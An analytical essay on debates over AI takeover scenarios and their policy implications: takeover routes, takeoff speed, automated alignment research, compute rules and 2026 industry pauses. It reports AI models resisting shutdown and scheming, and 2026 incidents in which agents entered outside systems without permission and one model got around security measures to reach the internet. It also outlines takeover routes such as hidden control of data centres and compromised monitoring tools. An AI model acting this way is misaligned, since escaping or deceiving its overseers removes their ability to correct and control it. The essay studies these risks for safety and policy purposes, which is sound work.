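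### Long chains and many routes

A critic argued in 2022 that every AI takeover story relies on a chain of doubtful steps. New weapons require factories, materials, repeated tests and practical skills that engineers learn only by building things. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years from initial design to production at scale. Napoleon and other leaders with devoted followers relied on their personal presence, which an AI communicating by text or video might lack. The critic also doubted that more thinking would greatly speed up science, since the number of academic papers published each year had grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years and progress had not obviously accelerated.

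If a story has six steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the whole story has a 26% chance. But if the AI has two independent ways to complete each step, each with an 80% chance, then each step has a 96% chance and the whole story has a 78% chance. The criticism is therefore strongest where there are few substitutes. An AI that can't inspire loyalty might pay, threaten or deceive people instead, but it has fewer ways to run an industry without human workers. The F-35 example is also more of a problem for an AI in a hurry than for a patient one, which could let people spend those 15 years building the weapons for it.

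Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, accepted much of this criticism. He agreed that the usual story, in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over, has many "burdensome details", and he looked for alternatives to each. An AI might not need superintelligence if it were good enough at hacking, persuasion or biological warfare. It might not need to escape, because a company could release it for profit, or follow its advice so faithfully that the AI was effectively in charge.

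An AI might not wait for a decisive strategic advantage if it thought a rival AI might act first. Sotala therefore added the concept of a *major strategic advantage*, which means enough capability to cause a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. A failed attack on that scale could weaken governments and make a later AI harder to stop.

Sotala's summary table lists options for how large an advantage the AI has, where its abilities come from, how it becomes free to act and how many AIs there are. Choosing one option from each list gives more than 300 combinations, but some make little sense, and they are far from independent chances of disaster. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala said that his four routes to a decisive advantage could overlap, since an AI that gained power gradually might later find a way to gain much more. His work makes it hard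 to dismiss the danger by attacking one detail, but a long list of routes doesn't make the total probability high.

The most damaging criticism would be of something that nearly every route to takeover needs, such as the ability to turn intelligence into power. Grace (2022) questions this ability in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, mostly because the American lives in a society that has accumulated knowledge and tools. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. Grace also notes that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but have no control over them.

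If Grace is right, an AI somewhat smarter than any person would still be far weaker than humanity, whichever weapon it chose. Her argument is less convincing against hundreds of millions of copies working together, as in Karnofsky's scenario, because the copies would form a society of their own. Grace concedes some of this, since her best guess is that AI systems would easily beat people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. She also points out that people might refuse to give AI systems the jobs, legal rights and trust that make clever humans influential. Such a refusal would hinder most takeover routes that start with ordinary work in companies and governments, but it would be less of an obstacle to an AI that hacks its way in.

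### Can anything count against the story?

If the answer to every refuted mechanism is that a superintelligence would find another one, no discovery about technology could count as evidence against a takeover. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which they say relies on parables, a long fictional story about an AI called Sable and "long chains of abstract reasoning". They mainly criticize the book's theory of what AI systems will want, but the complaint applies equally well to its account of how an AI would win.

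Barnett and colleagues want a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems. A commenter on a repost of their essay objected to their insistence on empirical evidence, but Barnett and colleagues do not ask to see a hostile superintelligence before believing in one.

A better reply is that the optimists have the same problem. Someone who expects AI to become extremely capable and then kill everyone may make the same predictions for the next five years as someone who expects it to remain harmless at that level of capability. If so, nothing observed in those years can show which of them is right. This is a fair point, but it should make both of them less confident, and it doesn't excuse a theory that would fit any observation.

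It helps to test each step of a takeover story separately. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* accompanies a video retelling of the Sable story and lists published evidence on how realistic it is. The list includes research on AI models that resist shutdown, appear to notice when they are being tested, or scheme against their developers. This research makes the early part of the story more believable. Nothing on the list concerns molecular machines or factories without workers, which come later in the story and remain mostly theoretical.

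Barnett and colleagues also doubt there will be a sharp line between AI that is too weak to resist people and AI that is certain to beat them. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. If AI systems spend years at that intermediate level, developers can find problems and correct them. This is a good objection to a sudden takeover, but a weaker one to scenarios in which people spend those years handing factories and armies over to AI.

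### Where the technology is essential

Some arguments about AI risk depend heavily on the particular technology. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that AI would speed up the invention of catastrophic tools and give more people access to them. If nanotechnology is impossible, that argument applies to one fewer tool.

Only one takeover scenario requires a specific technology, a fast and secret takeover by a single system in a world with few robots. The AI would need a single technology that could overcome resistance, replace human workers and stay hidden while it multiplied. The only proposed technologies that fit are molecular nanotechnology and an engineered biological equivalent. Without either, the AI would have to take the gamble in Byrnes's thought experiment and rebuild from salvaged chips and a couple of robots.

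An AI with ten years to spare could let people build the robots. One willing to be detected could make deals with governments, and a large group of AIs that already ran the factories and armies might not need to build anything. In the nested example, the 10% of worlds ruled out when nanotechnology fails are those where no such alternative was available.

If nanotechnology is impossible, the argument for an AI takeover weakens most for people who expect a hard takeoff, because they expect superintelligence to arrive while robots are still scarce. Christiano's argument would weaken very little, since he expects AI to have transformed research and industry before anyone could build nanotechnology. Yudkowsky could still rely on the earlier parts of the Sable story, but the AI would then have to stay hidden, or at least trusted, for years.

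## What the disagreement changes in safety research and policy

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity, but they disagree about how much practice people will get before one exists. The answer affects which research is worth doing now, which laws would help, and whether it is safe to wait for a warning.

### The first critical try

In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky argues that people must align a dangerously powerful AI on the "first critical try". Engineers usually improve a design by watching it fail, but nobody would be left to learn from the failure of an AI that killed everyone. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. He accepts that alignment has to work the first time an AI is able to take over, but rejects the claim that researchers can learn nothing about alignment from experiments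 and failures before then.

Christiano thinks AI researchers can study alignment failures before a failure would be disastrous, much as a parachute designer can drop weighted dummies before a person jumps. They can build small models that show a particular failure. They can also work on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a neural network, where they have set standards that they can't yet meet.

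Yudkowsky doubts that weak systems will show the most dangerous problems, such as an AI changing its outward behaviour to look aligned. Christiano answers that researchers can study this deception in advance. He also expects developers to keep training AI systems as they gradually become more capable, so that alignment methods never have to work across one huge leap from a weak system to a very strong one.

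That answer depends on a soft takeoff. If Byrnes is right that the dangerous systems will have a different design from today's language models, researchers are practising on systems that don't behave like the dangerous ones. In *Foom & Doom 1* he recommends working out alignment methods and secure testing procedures while the new design still seems irrelevant, because there may be no time later. He therefore studies the brain, the closest thing to the new design that anyone can examine today.

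Someone who shares Christiano's view has more reason to work on the models companies are selling now. But Christiano doesn't think good experiments guarantee a good result. Researchers may disagree about which experiments resemble the real danger, and a company can go ahead without settling the question. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, though not for science.

### Alignment research by AI

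If AI speeds up the research that makes it dangerous, it might also speed up safety research. Christiano expects AI to help by proposing ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting fixes. He thinks it will be able to do a little of each well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can, he expects it to speed up alignment research greatly too. A short takeoff might therefore include much more safety work than its length suggests.

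How much AI's help with alignment research improves safety depends on how much AI also speeds up its own development. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away at the present pace, and alignment also needs ten years of work. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, both finish in two years. If it makes AI development five times as fast but alignment research only twice as fast, researchers will have done four of the ten years' alignment work when the dangerous system arrives.

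The best evidence on this comes from August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of AI agents ten known problems to fix in small language models. The problems included deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests in disguise. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on several tests, using the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

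$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{old score}}.$$

The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. An agent therefore couldn't win by doing very well on two tests and ignoring a third.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the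 researchers received $150 an hour. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results.

In a test closer to what a takeoff would require, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, Sonnet was working to raise the score on that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

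These results support Christiano's expectation that AI will become useful for alignment before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. They also add to the evidence against Byrnes's view of language models as ordinary productivity tools, since the agents chose their own research directions. But every problem in the study came with a score that the agents could try to improve. A new kind of failure would have no such test, and one that appeared only after days of independent work would be slow to study.

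In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this limitation could be fatal even if the AIs doing the research are honestly trying to help. Their group, at the UK's AI Security Institute, is concerned with tasks where people can't reliably judge the answer, such as deciding whether a thousand experiments show that a new system is safe. Developers can quickly test whether an AI has become better at mathematics, but they can't safely give it a chance to seize power to see whether it would. An AI trained to produce research that people approve of will also tend to make mistakes that people don't notice.

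Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose there is an even chance that a new AI is secretly hostile, and it passes five tests. A safe AI always passes, and a hostile one passes each test 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the AI is hostile falls to about one in 100,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all five share a flaw that lets any hostile AI pass. The chance that it is hostile is then

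$$\frac{0.05}{1+0.05} \approx 4.8\%,$$

or about one in 21. Five AI researchers that are copies of one model could easily design tests with the same flaw.

Many plans would have each generation of AI help to check the next. If each step from one generation to the next has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that ten in a row all go well is about 60%. A more gradual takeoff makes each step smaller and probably safer, but it also requires more steps.

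Byrnes also objects that an unaligned AI would not care about solving alignment. At best it would try to impress its judges, who have often been impressed by wrong ideas. His other objection is that by the time a brain-like AI could do useful alignment research, it could very easily invent superintelligence. It would need only a little more trial and error to make itself stronger, but making itself safe would require anticipating entirely new problems. This objection applies only if he is right about the new design, while the first also applies to language models. Christiano points out, however, that checking a proposal is usually much easier than inventing one.

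### One decisive act or many smaller ones

Suppose one careful company builds an aligned superintelligence and a careless rival is three months behind. The careful company's success doesn't protect anyone from the rival's AI. This is why Yudkowsky thinks the first group to succeed would need to perform a "pivotal act", such as using its AI to disable the powerful computers everyone else would need to build their own.

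Christiano objects that a company able to do this could also impose any other policy. Governments would correctly see the project as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. A company that openly planned a pivotal act might start the race or war it hoped to prevent. Christiano admits that persuading governments through ordinary politics to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success, but he thinks it is more likely than Yudkowsky's overall odds of human survival suggest.

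He prefers many smaller contributions, including better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the danger. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5% a year, or 40% over ten years. Five measures that each remove a fifth of the remaining risk would cut it to 1.6% a year, or 15% over ten years, without any one of them being pivotal.

This works only if people have time to put the measures in place and a stronger AI can't defeat them all at once. Byrnes expects neither condition to hold. He sees only two ways AI could help make superintelligence safe: a pivotal act, or a very powerful AI with good motives that does what it thinks best instead of following instructions. Both require people to trust one system with overwhelming power, which he finds terrifying. He considers them because he expects the whole transition to take two years or less, so they would be a very bad choice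 in a takeoff that gave governments time to act.

### Rules for large data centres

If powerful AI needs enormous data centres, governments know whom to regulate. Shulman suggested to Patel that the United States and its allies could forbid any training run that exceeded earlier ones by a certain amount until government inspectors had approved it. He thought companies would need such an outside limit if they were only months apart, because each could tell itself that a competitor would take the same risk anyway, so holding back would lose it the profits without making the world much safer. He was less sure that officials would choose good standards, because they would have to decide between experts who disagreed.

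Some laws already use computing power to decide which models need extra checks. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$. Byrnes's estimate for a human-level AI is a thousandth of GPT-4's figure, or 1/500 of the European threshold. He expects tens of thousands of people and groups to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known, and he thinks it is only slightly helpful for governments to know where the giant data centres are.

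Regulators would have to control research instead, and he considers that hopeless because the important work is small experiments that researchers publish freely online. The United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and courts found the restrictions unconstitutional. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers he fears most, who can present their work as a safer alternative.

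The critic who answered Byrnes expects early versions of the new design to be about a thousand times less efficient than the brain. On Byrnes's figures, training one would take about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, enough to bring it under the European rule. But the requirement would then fall as the software improved. If the first system needs $C_0$ operations and the requirement shrinks by a factor of $g$ each year, a fixed limit of $C$ covers new systems of the same ability for

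$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/C)}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

If software became three times as efficient each year, the European limit would cover them for less than eight months. If the first dangerous system needed $10^{27}$ operations, the same limit would cover it for a little over four years. Rules based on computing power can therefore provide extra time in a takeoff that depends on huge data centres, but they become less useful as software improves and would have little effect in the takeoff that Byrnes expects.

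### Protecting laboratories, computers and weapons

Rules on training are meant to prevent a dangerous AI from being built. Other safeguards would make it harder for such an AI to gain power, and their value depends on how the AI tries to gain it.

| Route to losing control | Useful safeguards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret self-copying machines | Checks on orders to commercial laboratories | Little use once a working machine exists |
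| Early biological threats | The same checks, disease monitoring and vaccines | They must be ready before the threat |
| Hidden control of data centres | Secure computers and monitoring software that AI didn't write | People may not notice that they have failed |
| A disobedient automated army | Human control of weapons and robot factories | Rival countries may not accept the same limits |
| Gradual handover of decisions | Manual backups and staff who can use them | They cost money every year and may seem pointless |

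Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario begins with orders to commercial laboratories, and a biological attack might begin the same way. Laboratories that check orders and refuse suspicious ones could obstruct both, so the checks are useful even if people disagree about whether molecular nanotechnology is possible.

Computer security matters most in Shulman's scenarios, and it has to come early. Once AI has written the tools that people use to check its work, it may be too late to start checking. Patel brought up a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, who explained how a programmer could hide a secret way into an operating system by putting it in the tool that translates the system's code. Somebody reading the system's code would then find nothing wrong.

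Limits on automated weapons would help most in a soft takeoff, in which governments have years to build robot armies. A treaty would also need to cover who controls the robot factories, since an AI that ran them could build its own army.

### Warnings and responses in 2026

If AI becomes dangerous gradually, smaller failures should come first. Some did in 2026, when AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission during tests and training. These incidents involved language models, so they can't show whether a different kind of AI would give any warning. Even Christiano, who expects gradual progress, had not counted on a warning clear enough to persuade most people.

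OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

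Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the CEO's proposal. First, outside evaluators would get the same access to a company's systems as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also backed the call to slow down, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public. Withholding those abilities would help prevent misuse by customers, but would do nothing about an AI that became dangerous inside the laboratory.

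Governments were less willing to accept a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police".

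On 30 November Anthropic went further, saying it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, so it isn't a clear case of a company reacting to a warning.

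*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead. This fits Byrnes's view that a leader could deliberately slow a takeoff by months at most, because it could slow down only until its rivals caught up.

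The 14-day wait is more interesting as a way to slow self-improvement. In the fixed-hardware model with $r = 2$, ten doublings of software efficiency take 20 months, and the last takes about eight days. If a company had to stop all research for 14 days after each doubling, the nine waits between them would add only about four months. But the model's later doublings, which keep getting faster, could no longer occur infinitely many times in a finite time, because each would take at least two weeks. A fixed wait therefore slows research only slightly while progress is slow, and much more as progress speeds up.

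AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed a longer pause of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a new model to develop the next one. By the same calculation, this would add at most 18 to 27 months, roughly doubling the length of the takeoff. The actual delay could be shorter because a company could keep working with its older models during the wait. Amodei also wanted compulsory risk assessments and suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that the leading companies would be writing rules to suit themselves.

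In a proposal from OpenAI the same day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, addressed a different danger by calling for limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, with new safeguards required at each successive level. According to Business Standard, they argued that even an AI designed to obey could become hard to control once people could no longer understand its decisions. Most of the other measures are aimed at accidents or hostile systems, but this one could also slow a gradual loss of control, provided someone could decide where to set the levels and how to measure them.

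The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's strategy is to stay among the leaders and set an example that others copy, but Mowshowitz argues that this also encourages the others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends building AI by arguing that the risk depends on how carefully people build it. That is a reasonable reply if care can make the risk small, but Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether it can.

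By early December the warnings had led to delays of weeks and promises from several companies, but no binding international limit. That is more than would have happened if the world hadn't noticed the danger until the final day, but far less than Yudkowsky thinks necessary.

### A halt, or a normal technology

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international ban on developing more powerful AI, which countries would be prepared to use force to uphold. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also make it illegal to publish research that makes AI more efficient.

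Because their plan bans research, it suits Byrnes's scenario better than a rule about giant data centres would. He expects developers to train the new kind of AI on perhaps ten such chips, so the limit would just catch them, though he thinks so few chips would be nearly impossible to track. Christiano agrees that not building powerful AI would avoid the danger, but warns that this needs a kind of international cooperation that has often failed in easier cases.

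Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend almost the opposite. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. Meanwhile, they think people can control AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. They want society to become more resilient to attacks and accidents, whatever causes them. They oppose restricting AI to a few approved companies, since everyone would then depend on those companies never failing.

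Slow economic growth in 2026 fits the view that AI is a normal technology, but the near-doubling of progress at Anthropic is harder to reconcile with it. Defenders of this view could reply that faster research inside one company does not mean faster change in hospitals and factories. This is a good answer to predictions of an economic boom, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky, because the AI he describes could become dangerous before many hospitals or factories had adopted it.

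Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic restrictions would make the world less safe if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if the danger turned out to be real, a world that had waited for proof could not recover.

Some measures don't depend on settling the disagreement about takeoff. Late in 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and several contributors to *AI 2027* published a list of points they agreed on. They supported transparency, auditing and incident reporting by AI companies, and wanted governments to have enough expertise to follow what those companies were doing. They also thought that AI should not yet control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Byrnes would add a public assurance that companies can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. He expects it to help only slightly, but it would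 cost almost nothing.
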